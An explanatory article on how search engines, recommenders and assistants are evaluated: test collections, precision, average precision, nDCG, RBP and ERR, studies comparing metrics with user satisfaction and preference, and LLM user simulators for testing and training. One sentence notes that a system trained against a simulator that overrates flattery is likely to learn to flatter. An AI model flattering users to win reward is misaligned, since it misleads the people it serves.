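# Automatic metrics, user satisfaction and simulated users: when each can be trusted to evaluate and train interactive systems

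## Precision, recall, satisfaction and simulated users: what the terms mean

Search engines, recommender systems and conversational assistants are meant to get people the information or items they want, and their developers need a way to tell whether a change has improved them. Developers usually use a system-centred metric, a score that a program computes from the system's output and a file of stored judgements, without involving users. They can also ask or watch the people who use the system, which costs more and often gives a different answer. A newer option, between these two, is to have a program play the user. Today that program is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and developers use it both to test assistants and to train them.

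### The test collection

System-centred metrics began with librarians. According to Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, debate over indexing schemes was largely philosophical until Cyril Cleverdon, librarian at the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, compared four schemes in an experiment. He based each test question on a known paper and counted a search as successful if it retrieved that paper. Critics objected that the questions were unrealistic and that finding one source paper was a poor test. They also pointed out that the method showed what a search had missed but not how much irrelevant material it had returned.

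Cleverdon's second experiment, finished in 1966, answered most of this. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) reports that about 200 researchers each wrote down, as a question, the problem that a recent paper of theirs addressed, and rated the paper's references for relevance to it on a scale of 1 to 5. Students then checked every document against every question and asked the researchers about anything else that looked relevant. The result was 1,400 documents, 221 questions and a complete set of labels.

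A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of search topics, and relevance judgements, which are an assessor's labels for how well each document matches each topic. A researcher runs a system on the topics, looks up the returned documents in the labels and computes a score. Once the labels exist, the evaluation doesn't need people to do any searching, and researchers can score a system built ten years later in the same way.

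Assessors cannot check every document in a collection of millions. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992 and set the standard for the field, therefore uses pooling. The organisers merge the top results from each participating system, most often the top 100, and assessors label only the documents in that pool. In TREC's main early collections, a document counted as relevant if any part of it was relevant, however small.

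All this relies on a much simplified model of the searcher. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) lists the assumptions: the information need never changes, relevance means being on the same topic, each document's relevance is independent of the others, a single query gets a single ranked list, and one set of labels represents all users. Real searchers violate every one of these assumptions. Sanderson recounts that William Cooper was already objecting in the early decades that an on-topic document can still be useless to the reader, for example because it is out of date or comes from a source nobody trusts.

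The method is still reasonably defensible as a way to compare systems. Lesk and Salton took 48 queries over 1,268 abstracts and collected labels from both the people who wrote the queries and subject experts. The two sets of labels often disagreed, mainly about lower-ranked documents, but three configurations of a search engine ranked in the same order with either set. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, say that test collections are reasonably reliable for determining which of two systems is better, but not much use for measuring how much either one helps a real person.

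### The metrics

Suppose a search returns ten results, six of them relevant, and the collection holds twenty relevant documents on the topic.

Precision = relevant results returned / all results returned = 6/10 = 0.6

Recall = relevant results returned / all relevant documents in the collection = 6/20 = 0.3

Improving recall tends to lower precision, and vice versa. A broader query finds more of the twenty but usually returns more irrelevant results too. Precision at *k*, or P@*k*, is precision computed over only the first *k* results.

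Neither number depends on the order of the ten results, and people read from the top. Average precision (AP) brings the order in. At each rank that holds a relevant document, take the precision of the list down to that point, add these values up, and divide by *R*, the number of relevant documents in the whole collection:

AP = (1/*R*) × Σ P@*i* × rel(*i*), summed over the ranks *i*, where rel(*i*) is 1 if the result at rank *i* is relevant and 0 if not

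If the six relevant results are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9, the precisions at those ranks are 1, 1, 1, 0.67, 0.63 and 0.67, which add up to 4.96. The fourteen relevant documents that the search missed count as zeros, so the sum is divided by 20, giving an AP of 0.25. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP across topics. If a second topic scored 0.75, MAP would be 0.50.

AP still treats a document as simply relevant or not. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, wanted credit for finding the best documents, and started from grades, for instance 0 (no value) to 3 (high value). Their cumulative gain (CG) is the sum of the grades down to some rank. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) shrinks each grade the further down it appears, since a reader is less likely to get that far. Normalised DCG (nDCG) divides the result by the DCG of the best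 possible ordering, so that a perfect list scores 1. In the form now most common:

CG@*k* = Σ grade(*i*), for *i* = 1 to *k*

DCG@*k* = Σ grade(*i*) / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to *k*

nDCG@*k* = DCG@*k* / DCG@*k* of the ideal list

Give the ten results the grades 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. CG is 12 and DCG is 7.05. If the twenty relevant documents comprise five of grade 3, five of grade 2 and ten of grade 1, the ideal top ten has a DCG of 12.04, and nDCG is 0.59. Turning the list upside down shows which metrics register order:

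| Metric | List as returned | Same list reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CG | 12 | 12 |
| AP | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| DCG | 7.05 | 4.43 |
| nDCG | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Several versions of nDCG are in use. Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided each grade by the logarithm of the rank itself and left the top of the list undiscounted. The textbook version in Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, replaces the grade with 2^grade − 1, which makes a top-grade document worth seven times as much as a marginal one instead of three times. On the example list, this version gives 0.55.

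Choosing a metric means assuming a kind of user, even if unintentionally. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* that P@10 suits someone who looks only at the first page of results. Sanderson gives an example from TREC of how much this choice can matter. Seven groups ran their search systems on a 20-gigabyte collection and on a 2-gigabyte subset of it. Precision over the first twenty results was on average 39% higher on the larger collection, because it held more relevant documents to fill those twenty places. When researchers studied the effect in a later round, with a still larger collection, MAP did not improve. The larger collection would clearly help a web searcher who wants a few good pages, but a patent searcher who has to find everything would see the same proportion of irrelevant documents as before.

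### Four things called the user's verdict

"What users think" is at least as slippery as relevance. The phrase covers four different measurements.

User satisfaction, in the strict sense, is a person's own rating of how well the system met their need. Researchers usually collect it with a short questionnaire after a task or session, on a scale such as 1 to 5. It is the only one of the four that comes from asking people directly about their experience, but the ratings are imprecise, since two people may score the same experience differently.

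A preference is a choice between two systems. The researcher shows someone two outputs, or lets them try both systems, and asks which is better. People seem to find it easier to be consistent in these choices than in absolute judgements. Sanderson cites an early study by Rees and Schultz in which groups of judges agreed almost perfectly on the relative order of documents, whereas other studies had found rather poor agreement on absolute judgements of relevance. But a preference doesn't show whether either option was any good.

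Task success is whether the person did what they came to do, such as book a table or find the right fact. Someone else can often check this, which makes it look objective, but Balog and Zhai note that the task has to be unambiguous. Booking a table meets that condition, but a good deal of searching is reading around a subject to see what is there, which has no definite end.

Behaviour is what people do: clicks, rewritten queries, time spent, leaving. The system's logs record it without anyone answering questions, and companies gather it in bulk through A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a live system. But it is hard to interpret. Coghlan and colleagues report that most attention goes to the top result and falls off rapidly after it, so a click partly reflects the result's position. Balog and Zhai observe that a searcher may stop because they are satisfied, frustrated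 or out of time, but the log can look the same in all three cases.

Task success, satisfaction ratings, preferences between systems and behaviour such as clicks can disagree. A traveller who gets the right train booked after six rounds of correction has succeeded, but may still rate the assistant two out of five. Another may give five out of five to a fluent wrong answer because they don't yet know it is wrong. Someone may rate two systems four out of five each, but choose the same one every time they see both. A results page with no clicks may have answered the question on the page itself or offered nothing worth opening. A metric can therefore agree with one of these measures and not another, so the claim that it "predicts what users think" means little unless it specifies which measure.

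A controlled study with recruited participants can gather all four, but recruitment is expensive, and participants can't repeat a task afresh because they learn from the first attempt. Live tests reach far more people but offer much less control, require a working product, and expose real customers to bad variants.

### The user simulator

The problem is worse in conversation because what a person types depends on the assistant's last reply. The possible replies are endless, so no set of stored labels can cover a whole exchange. This is the main reason interest in user simulators revived.

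A user simulator is a program that produces a user's actions or messages, a user's ratings, or both. In Balog and Zhai's formal version it is a function π that picks the next action *a*:

*a* = π(*T*, *U*, *S*, *H*)

Here *T* is the task, *U* is information about the user (age, expertise, patience), *S* is the system, and *H* is everything that has happened so far. The function may be a few rules, a statistical model, or a language model instructed to play a customer.

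Balog and Zhai also argue that the old metrics are simulators already, only very naive ones. Precision describes a user who reads *n* results whatever is in them and comes away with the relevant ones, so that the score is gain divided by effort. Moffat and Zobel made the user explicit in 2008 with rank-biased precision, in which the reader always looks at the first result and after each one goes on to the next with probability *p*:

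RBP = (1 − *p*) × Σ rel(*i*) × *p*^(*i* − 1)

With *p* at 0.5, the simulated reader looks at two results on average, and the example list above scores 0.90. With *p* at 0.8, a more patient reader looks at five on average, and the same list scores 0.63.

A modern user simulator can take the user's turns in a conversation, which includes asking and answering questions, complaining and giving up, and it can rate the system at the end. It helps to distinguish these two jobs because a program may be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might write messages that pass for a customer's but give every conversation the top rating, and checking that the messages are realistic would not reveal this. The two jobs can also be split. A researcher can have a simulator hold the conversation and then use a fixed rule to check whether a booking was made, or can give transcripts of real people's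 conversations to an LLM judge, a large language model that rates output in place of a person.

Simulators also have two uses. The first is to evaluate a finished system by running it against a few thousand simulated users. The second is to train a system by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives a number for each attempt (the reward signal) and adjusts itself to get higher numbers. Designers of dialogue systems adopted this second use early, because recorded conversations contain only the strategies somebody had already tried, whereas a simulated user can respond to any number of new ones. Training is the more dangerous use. An error in the simulator makes a test result wrong, but in training it can change how the system behaves, because the system adjusts to whatever earns reward. If the simulator overrates flattery, for example, the system is likely to learn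 to flatter.

Behavioural realism is how closely a simulator's actions or messages match those of real users. It is the natural first thing to check before using a score or a simulated verdict to support a claim about real users, and Balog and Zhai treat it as a condition of trusting anything else. They add that a simulator can be useful without being perfect, since picking the better of two systems is less demanding than measuring how much good either one does.

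Suppose people complete 70% of their tasks with system A and 60% with system B, while simulated users complete 90% and 80%. The simulator ranks the two systems correctly but overestimates both success rates by twenty percentage points. Ranking agreement measures how closely the simulator's ordering of many systems matches people's, usually with a rank correlation. Calibration error is the average gap, over groups of tasks, between a system's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people. A developer could still use this simulator to choose between A and B, but not to tell customers how often A succeeds.

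## Testing a search metric against real searchers

To test a metric, a researcher takes two systems that score differently on it, gives both to people, and checks whether they do better, or are more satisfied, with the higher-scoring one. For decades almost nobody did this. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, call the omission "perhaps surprising", given that test collections exist to simulate users. The little evidence there was cast doubt on the metrics. The paper cites a 1977 survey by Tagliacozzo in which about 18% of roughly 900 users of the medical database MEDLINE seemed dissatisfied with searches that had returned plenty of relevant documents, and a 1992 study by Su that found no significant link between precision and satisfaction.

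### The first controlled test

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) compared two formulas for weighting the words in a search. The baseline, TF*IDF, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a document and the rarer it is across the collection. The alternative was a version of Okapi, a newer formula that had done well at TREC. On 14 topics from two earlier TREC rounds, Okapi raised mean average precision from 0.21 to 0.39, an 81% gain and the largest among the formulas in the paper.

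They then recruited 24 searchers, half librarians and half graduate students, to search an archive of the *Financial Times* on six new topics. Each person searched three topics with one formula and three with the other, using the same interface, and had 20 minutes per topic. For one topic, searchers had to find as many countries that import Cuban sugar as they could and save a document for each. The outcome measure was instance recall, which for this topic is the share of all known importing countries that the saved documents cover.

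Instance recall averaged 0.33 with TF*IDF and 0.39 with Okapi, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226; if the two formulas were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time). Hersh and colleagues concluded that user experiments and batch evaluation, their term for scoring on a test collection, do not give the same results, though they noted that they had tried only one kind of task and six topics.

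Their figures support at least as well the reading that people improved by about as much as the metric did. When they scored the two formulas on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage in mean average precision shrank from 81% to 17.6%, close to the searchers' gain of 18.2%. The experiment probably failed to confirm the searchers' gain because it lacked statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real difference. The metric's gain on these topics was not statistically significant either: a paired t-test on the six pairs of average precision scores in the paper gives p = 0.24.

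| Topic | Relevant documents | Average precision, TF*IDF | Average precision, Okapi | Change | Searchers' instance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408i | 71 | 0.587 | 0.627 | +7% | no difference |
| 414i (Cuban sugar) | 16 | 0.205 | 0.285 | +39% | higher with Okapi |
| 428i (falling birth rates) | 40 | 0.055 | 0.229 | +319% | no difference |
| 431i | 161 | 0.469 | 0.569 | +21% | no difference |
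| 438i | 206 | 0.286 | 0.212 | −26% | no difference |
| 446i | 58 | 0.050 | 0.022 | −57% | no difference |

All of the searchers' gain came from the Cuban sugar topic. If the other five topics contributed nothing, an average gain of 0.06 over six topics means a gain of about 0.36 on that one. Such a result can never be significant in a simple paired test across topics, however large the gain. If people gain *d* on one of *n* topics and nothing on the rest, the mean gain and its standard error are both *d*/*n*, so their ratio, the test statistic *t*, is always exactly 1. With six topics, it would have to exceed 2.57 to be significant. Hersh and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model, but it also treated the six topics as a sample from a larger population, which is the right choice for drawing conclusions about untested topics.

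Low statistical power is only a partial defence of the metric, though. Searchers did no better on the topic of falling birth rates, where average precision quadrupled, and no worse on topic 446i, where it fell by more than half. Only about a dozen people searched each topic with each formula, so the results for single topics are rough, but the table shows no sign that searchers improved most on the topics where the metric rose most.

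The searchers also rated their satisfaction after each topic. Those who found a search easy, or felt confident that they had found everything, tended to have higher instance recall, but Hersh and colleagues did not find that satisfaction was associated with it.

### Bigger gaps and simpler tasks

The same laboratory tried again in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (Turpin and Hersh, 2001), using factual questions instead of lists of instances. According to *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008), 24 people used two systems with mean average precision of 0.27 and 0.35. That 30% advantage produced no significant difference in the number of questions they answered. The doubt about statistical power applies here too, because the study again had few searchers and only a handful of questions.

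One way round the problem is to make the gap between systems much wider and to control it exactly. Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, did this by manufacturing the search results. They took the real output of a research search engine, listed every correction that would turn it into a perfect answer, and applied corrections at random until the list reached the quality they wanted. Their yardstick was binary preference, or bpref. They computed it over single characters of text, because the engine returned passages and relevant passages vary in length:

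bpref = (1/*R*) × Σ (non-relevant characters ranked below *c*) / *N*, summed over the relevant characters *c*

Here *R* and *N* are the numbers of relevant and non-relevant characters. A list scores 100% if everything relevant comes before everything irrelevant.

Allan and colleagues built lists at eight levels from 50% to 98% and hired 33 people, six of whom they later excluded for misunderstanding the task. Each of the 45 topics had multiple answers. For one topic, participants had to find the US states and territories that hold caucuses instead of primaries, and the annotators had found 19. Participants had no time limit and stopped when they thought they had found every answer.

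Between the worst lists and the best, the average time per topic fell from 58 minutes to 40, and the share of answers found rose from 0.38 to 0.56. These gains were not steady. The rate at which people found answers jumped as the lists' accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, stayed nearly flat from there to 90%, and then rose steeply again. The unmodified research engine averaged 62% accuracy, on the flat stretch. Allan and colleagues estimate that on the easier topics, accuracy would have to improve by 25–40% before users gained anything.

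The flat stretch is suggestive but not firmly established. Topics the engine handled badly supplied the lists at 50%, 60% and 70%, while topics it handled well supplied those at 85%, 93% and 98%. The authors saw the same trends within each group, which makes this less of a concern. But they also ran t-tests between all pairs of the eight levels, 28 comparisons for each outcome, and they advise treating the significance figures with caution.

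A more robust finding is that people stopped too early whatever list they were given, which limits how much a better ranking can help. Even with nearly perfect lists, they decided they were done after finding fewer than 60% of the answers. Average recall was fairly low even for some topics where they had a hint about how many answers to expect.

Precision-based metrics score the results of a single query, so it is perhaps unsurprising that they fail to predict how well people collect instances or answer questions over many minutes. Turpin and Scholer (2006) suspected that the choice of tasks explained this failure, so in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* they tested simpler ones. Thirty people worked on 50 topics with manufactured result lists whose mean average precision ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. In one task they had to find a single relevant document as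 fast as they could, and in the other they had to find as many as possible in five minutes. According to a summary by Al-Maskari and colleagues, better lists did not significantly shorten the time to the first relevant document and only slightly increased the number found in five minutes.

This null result is harder to blame on a shortage of topics or a narrow gap, but the experiment may have paired the wrong metric with the task. Average precision depends on every relevant document, while someone who needs one good page doesn't need the rest. *The Psychophysics of Search* (Scholer, 2012), a later set of slides, describes an experiment that fixed this mismatch. The first result in each list was irrelevant, marginally relevant or highly relevant, and the other nine had the same pattern of relevance every time. Thirty-seven students had to imagine that their boss urgently needed one useful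 document.

The median time to save a document was 89.6 seconds when the first result was irrelevant, 80.9 when it was marginal and 70.5 when it was highly relevant (p < 0.0001 overall). Precision and DCG at rank 1 both reflect this difference in relevance, and both predicted how quickly people would finish. The difference in time between irrelevant and marginal first results was not significant by itself (p = 0.099), so Scholer recommends counting marginal documents as irrelevant when a metric needs a yes-or-no label. TREC's early rule counted them as relevant, because any relevant passage made the whole document relevant.

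### Asking searchers whether they are satisfied

A group at the University of Sheffield asked about satisfaction directly, in two studies with rather different results.

The first was Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough (2007), in *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction*. Twenty-six people each searched Google for four subjects, one each from artists, diseases, politicians and religions, with twelve minutes for each. They graded the first ten pages from their best query as highly relevant, reasonably relevant or not relevant. Then they rated how satisfied they were with the accuracy of the results, their coverage and their ranking, each on a three-point scale. The researchers computed four metrics from the grades and correlated them with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship:

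| Metric | Satisfaction with ranking | Satisfaction with accuracy | Satisfaction with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative gain | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| DCG | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| nDCG | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The simplest sums did best. nDCG, the most refined of the four, did very badly, mainly because the researchers normalised it against the best ordering of the same ten results, so ten mediocre pages in the right order score a perfect 1. The high figures in the other rows probably overstate how well the metrics track satisfaction. The same person graded the pages and rated their satisfaction within a few minutes, and someone who has just marked eight out of ten pages as relevant is unlikely to report being unhappy with them. In ordinary use, an assessor who doesn't know the searcher supplies the relevance labels.

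The 2008 study used such outside labels. Al-Maskari and colleagues ran 56 TREC topics through three search engines and, for each topic, called the engine with the highest average precision the good system and the one with the lowest the bad system. The same engine could therefore be good on one topic and bad on another. This method produced a wide gap in average precision, 0.20 for the good system against 0.05 for the bad. Fifty-six students then searched eight topics each, with seven minutes per topic, using the good system for four and the bad system for the other four, through the same interface.

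The good system did better on every measure. People saved an average of 3.37 relevant documents with it instead of 2.21, needed fewer queries, and found their first relevant document sooner. Satisfaction rose from 2.04 to 2.34 on a scale of 1 to 4. All of these differences were significant. But a fourfold improvement in average precision raised satisfaction by only 0.3 of a point, which left the average in the lower half of the scale. Of the 112 combinations of topic and system, only 10 had an average satisfaction of 3 or more.

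Al-Maskari and colleagues then sorted the topics by the size of the gap and split them into four groups of 14:

| Group of topics | Average precision, bad → good | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction (1–4) | p for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.05 → 0.47 | 3.16 → 5.00 | 2.21 → 2.35 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.04 → 0.19 | 2.18 → 4.08 | 2.20 → 2.70 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.07 → 0.12 | 1.87 → 2.49 | 1.72 → 2.31 | < 0.01 |
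| Smallest gap | 0.02 → 0.03 | 1.61 → 1.98 | 2.04 → 2.29 | 0.14 |

The number of documents saved increased more on topics where the gap in average precision was larger, as it should if test collections predict real benefits to searchers. Satisfaction, however, rose least, and not significantly, on the topics where average precision improved ninefold, and rose most on topics where the gap was only 0.05.

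The paper attributes this to noise: people differ in their experience, in how they read a topic and in what they count as relevant, so satisfaction is hard to measure. It suggests that many earlier studies failed to find an effect for the same reason. This is plausible, especially with only 14 topics in each group. When the groups were merged into two halves of 28 topics, satisfaction improved significantly in both, but it rose by 0.35 in the half with the larger gaps and by 0.42 in the half with the smaller ones. Noise could hide a relationship between the size of the gap and the size of the benefit, but these results show no sign of one. At the level of single topics, the correlation between average precision and satisfaction was 0.12. Precision over the first 200 results had the highest correlation, 0.36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in satisfaction.

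More favourable evidence came from Google, where Huffman and Hochster (2007) found that the relevance of the top three results strongly predicted satisfaction with a whole search session. But according to Al-Maskari and colleagues, seven participants assessed 200 queries taken from Google's logs, so they were estimating how satisfied the original searchers would have been.

### Showing people two lists at once

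By 2010, study results seemed contradictory. Studies that measured how well people performed found little or no effect unless the systems differed greatly, while a few studies that let people choose between results found clear preferences even for small differences. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to searchers' ability to adapt. In one experiment they cite, by Smith and Kantor (2008), 36 people searched for 12 topics each, using either a normal web search engine or a version whose results started at rank 300. Both groups found what they needed about equally often, but those with the worse engine typed more queries, an extra effort that a measure of success alone will miss. Joachims showed that people who get poor results still click on the top ones, so clicks on a single list may not reveal that the list was poor.

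In a side-by-side test, the researcher shows a person two result lists and asks which is better. The person can't make up for the worse list by rewording the query. Because the same person judges both lists at the same time and on the same topic, it doesn't matter whether that person is a generous or a harsh rater, or whether the topic is easy. Those differences between people and topics are a large part of the noise in ratings and search times, and the direct comparison cancels most of it.

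Sanderson and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale than anyone before them. They took 19 sets of results that research groups had submitted to a TREC web search task and picked pairs of lists that were close in quality, with the same number of relevant documents in the top ten for the topic as a whole. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the query, a sentence describing what the imagined searcher wanted, and the two lists in random positions. They could choose the left list, the right list, "equally good" or "neither relevant".

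One comparison in five was a trap, in which one of the lists came from an unrelated topic. The researchers threw out all the answers from the 46 people, out of 342, who got a trap wrong. The remaining 296 judged 250 combinations of list pair and information need across 30 topics. The whole study, including pilots, cost just under $60.

The table gives the share of cases in which most workers preferred the list with the higher score. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) depends only on how high the first relevant result appears. ERR (expected reciprocal rank), a related metric, also takes later results into account.

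| Metric | All pairs with different scores | One list had nothing relevant | Both lists had something relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 65% | 72% | 58% |
| MRR | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| ERR | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| Precision@10 | 62% | 72% | 49% |

Because some votes were tied, a coin toss would score a little under 50% on this measure. Excluding ties, nDCG scored the preferred list higher in 160 of 226 cases (71%), which is clearly better than chance but far from dependable. Much of this success came from easy cases, where one list had nothing useful. The average nDCG difference was about the same in those cases (0.158) as in the others (0.166), so a complete failure seems to affect people's preferences more than it affects nDCG.

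Where both lists had something relevant, precision at 10 was right 43 times and wrong 37 times, which is close to guessing. The selection of pairs probably put it at a disadvantage, since choosing lists with equal numbers of relevant documents removes much of the difference that precision measures. The differences among the other three metrics are too small to rank them.

The workers also explained their choices, and 1,307 of these comments gave a usable preference. The most common reasons were that a list was on topic (332) or contained a particular link they wanted (265), such as the Wikipedia page or an official site. Others mentioned the order of results, which nDCG measures. A smaller number complained about advertising, duplicates, dead links or a page they found disreputable, and a relevance label for a single document can't record most of these problems.

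Sirotkin (2011), in *Predicting user preferences*, ran a similar test with a much wider gap. Thirty-one first-year students supplied queries they cared about. He fetched the top 50 results for each from a major search engine and made two lists, one in the original order and one shuffled. The students used the two side by side, said which was better, and later graded the results one at a time. He scored each metric by what he called the preference identification ratio:

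PIR = (preferences predicted correctly − preferences predicted wrongly) / all cases with a preference

Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. nDCG reached 0.84, and precision and average precision about 0.80. Sirotkin describes the 0.84 as 84% correct, but the formula subtracts wrong predictions from correct ones, so the share of correct predictions is between 84% and 92%, depending on how often the metric produced a tie. On the same scale, nDCG in the study by Sanderson and colleagues scores about 0.42.

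Several things may explain the difference. Sirotkin's lists differed much more from each other, and students rather than TREC assessors supplied the grades. He also tuned the threshold for declaring a tie on the data he then reported, which he acknowledges may have inflated the results. Even so, the students preferred the shuffled list in about 26% of cases. All three metrics predicted preferences best when they counted only the first six to nine results, and got worse after that, perhaps because few people read further.

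Preference has limits as an outcome measure. Sanderson and colleagues call the side-by-side display a simulation of search and warn that it "says nothing about whether users are more satisfied with their search". Their workers were not searching for anything of their own, saw each pair for about a minute, and never had to use what they found. Sanderson and colleagues left it to later work to test whether preference leads to satisfaction.

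### Choosing the outcome, the gap and the number of topics

Interleaving uses clicks to infer which of two rankings people with real needs prefer. *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) describes a version modelled on picking teams in a playground. In each round, the best remaining result from each ranking is added to a single list, and a coin toss decides which ranking goes first. The list looks ordinary to the user. If the user clicks on more of ranking A's results, that search counts as a vote for A. This method keeps the sensitivity of a direct comparison without an artificial display, but it measures behaviour, and a user may click on a result that disappoints.

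They applied the method at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to five pairs of ranking formulas from its normal development, using around 200,000 real searches per pair. They also scored every formula on about 12,000 queries with human relevance labels. nDCG over the first five results correlated well with the clicks, at 0.88. The correlations for average precision and precision were 0.69 and 0.66, neither significant. Five pairs are very few for a correlation, and three were comparisons among the same three formulas. For the smallest change, the formula that did better on clicks did worse on the labels.

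This study is useful to testers because its changes were the size that developers of a mature search engine have to decide about. The largest was worth 1.4 points of nDCG out of 100, and the smaller ones 0.2 points or less. By contrast, the good and bad systems of Al-Maskari and colleagues differed by 15 points of average precision. A metric that passes a test with a gap like that can be trusted to detect a very large difference in quality, but the result is only weak evidence that it can tell which of two competent systems is better. Testing at a realistic gap takes far more resources, though.

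Radlinski and Craswell measured how many queries it takes to compare two ranking formulas by drawing random samples of queries and counting how many samples favoured the formula its developers believed to be better. With 50 to 200 queries, the usual size of a TREC test, nDCG favoured it in 50% to 90% of samples, depending on the pair. Reliable answers took about 5,000 labelled queries for the larger changes and more than 10,000 for the smaller ones, or about 50,000 interleaved searches. They also cite Voorhees and Buckley, who found that on 50 topics, two systems had to differ by five or six points of mean average precision before the direction of the difference was reliable. If a metric needs thousands of queries to separate two systems, a study with a few dozen people is very unlikely to show whether it separated them correctly.

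A rough calculation before the study starts shows what it could detect. For an 80% chance of finding an average difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level:

number of topics ≈ 7.85 × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the difference from one topic to the next. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of topics needed. In the experiment by Hersh and colleagues, if one topic gained 0.36 and the others nothing, *s* is 0.147 and *d* is 0.06, so the study needed about 47 topics but had only six. Recruiting more searchers would not have made up for the missing topics, because it would have measured the result on Cuban sugar more precisely without showing how many other topics behave like it. Al-Maskari and colleagues spread their searchers better, with 56 people over 56 topics, so that about four people searched each topic on each system.

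A study that finds no significant difference should also report the range of differences its data allow. For the searchers in the first experiment, a rough calculation from the p-value of 0.226 gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.05 in instance recall to a gain of about 0.17. The data are compatible with Okapi being slightly worse for people than the old formula, but also with it helping them find about 50% more instances.

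## Finding out why a higher score does not satisfy users

Even a study with enough topics may find that the higher-scoring system leaves people no happier. The reason matters because some causes are faults in the metric's arithmetic that an evaluator can fix quickly, while others lie in what people do with the results, which no formula applied to a list can capture. Sirotkin (2012), in *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, warns that a score might reflect a user's probable satisfaction, the likelihood that they will use the engine again, their ability to find every document they wanted, or nothing interesting. Different causes tend to leave different traces in the data, which can help an evaluator tell them apart.

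### Normalisation

A list of three results graded 1 (reasonably relevant) has a cumulative gain of 3 and a DCG of 2.13, while a list of three results graded 2 (highly relevant) has a cumulative gain of 6 and a DCG of 4.26. But both lists have an nDCG of 1 if the evaluator has labels only for the results on the page. The "ideal" list is then the best reordering of those results, and three equal grades are already in their best order.

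Al-Maskari and colleagues used this pair to explain why nDCG tracked satisfaction much less closely than DCG did in their 2007 study of Google searches, although they computed both from the same grades. Average nDCG was 0.87 even though only 63% of the results were relevant, and the correlation between nDCG and precision was 0.14.

More complete labels fix most of this. If the evaluator knows that the collection holds three documents of grade 2, the ideal DCG is 4.26 for both lists, and the mediocre one scores 0.5. But a problem remains when some topics have better documents available than others. On a topic where nothing better than grade 1 exists, the list 1, 1, 1 still scores a perfect 1. On a topic with plenty of grade 2 documents, the list 2, 2, 1 scores only 0.88, even though it gives the reader better documents.

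Dividing DCG by the ideal list's DCG does no harm when an evaluator compares two engines on one topic with a shared ideal list, because both scores are divided by the same number. It causes problems when the evaluator uses the scores to predict which searches left people unhappy. The evaluator can check for this by recomputing the correlation between scores and satisfaction with plain DCG. If the correlation recovers, normalisation had weakened it.

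### How far people read

A metric can also fail because its formula describes a reader unlike real ones. Recall is an extreme case, because searchers cannot see the documents that a system failed to return and so can hardly be unhappy about missing them. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, criticised recall as poorly founded. Their alternative, rank-biased precision (RBP), models a reader who goes on to the next result with the same probability *p* whatever they have just seen.

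Real people often stop once they have what they came for. *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009) makes a similar complaint about DCG, in which a document at a given position earns the same credit whatever appears above it. Its replacement, expected reciprocal rank (ERR), describes a reader who works down the list and stops at the first result that satisfies them:

ERR = Σ (1/*i*) × *R*(*i*) × Π (1 − *R*(*j*)), where the product runs over the ranks *j* above *i*

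*R*(*i*) = (2^grade(*i*) − 1) / 2^(highest possible grade)

*R*(*i*) is the chance that result *i* satisfies a reader who looks at it. The product is the chance that no result above it has satisfied the reader, and the factor 1/*i* makes the score higher when the reader stops earlier. With yes-or-no labels, *R* is 0.5 for a relevant result and 0 for any other.

Suppose list A has one relevant result, at the top, and list B has two, at ranks 2 and 3:

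| Metric | List A: relevant, not, not | List B: not, relevant, relevant |
|---|---|---|
| RBP, *p* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| RBP, *p* = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| ERR | 0.50 | 0.33 |

ERR scores A higher than B, while RBP scores B higher if the reader is patient. Changing the value of *R* for a relevant result would not reverse ERR's order, because B's score is at most five-sixths of A's. Under RBP the two lists tie when *p* is about 0.62, meaning the reader looks at 2.6 results on average, and B scores higher for any reader more patient than that.

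The pair comes from *How Much Freedom Does An Effectiveness Metric Really Have?*, where Moffat and Mackenzie (2023) say that users might prefer either list. Precision, average precision and nDCG score B higher, while reciprocal rank scores A higher. With yes-or-no labels, there are eight possible lists of three results, which make 28 pairs, and this is the only pair that sensible metrics can rank differently.

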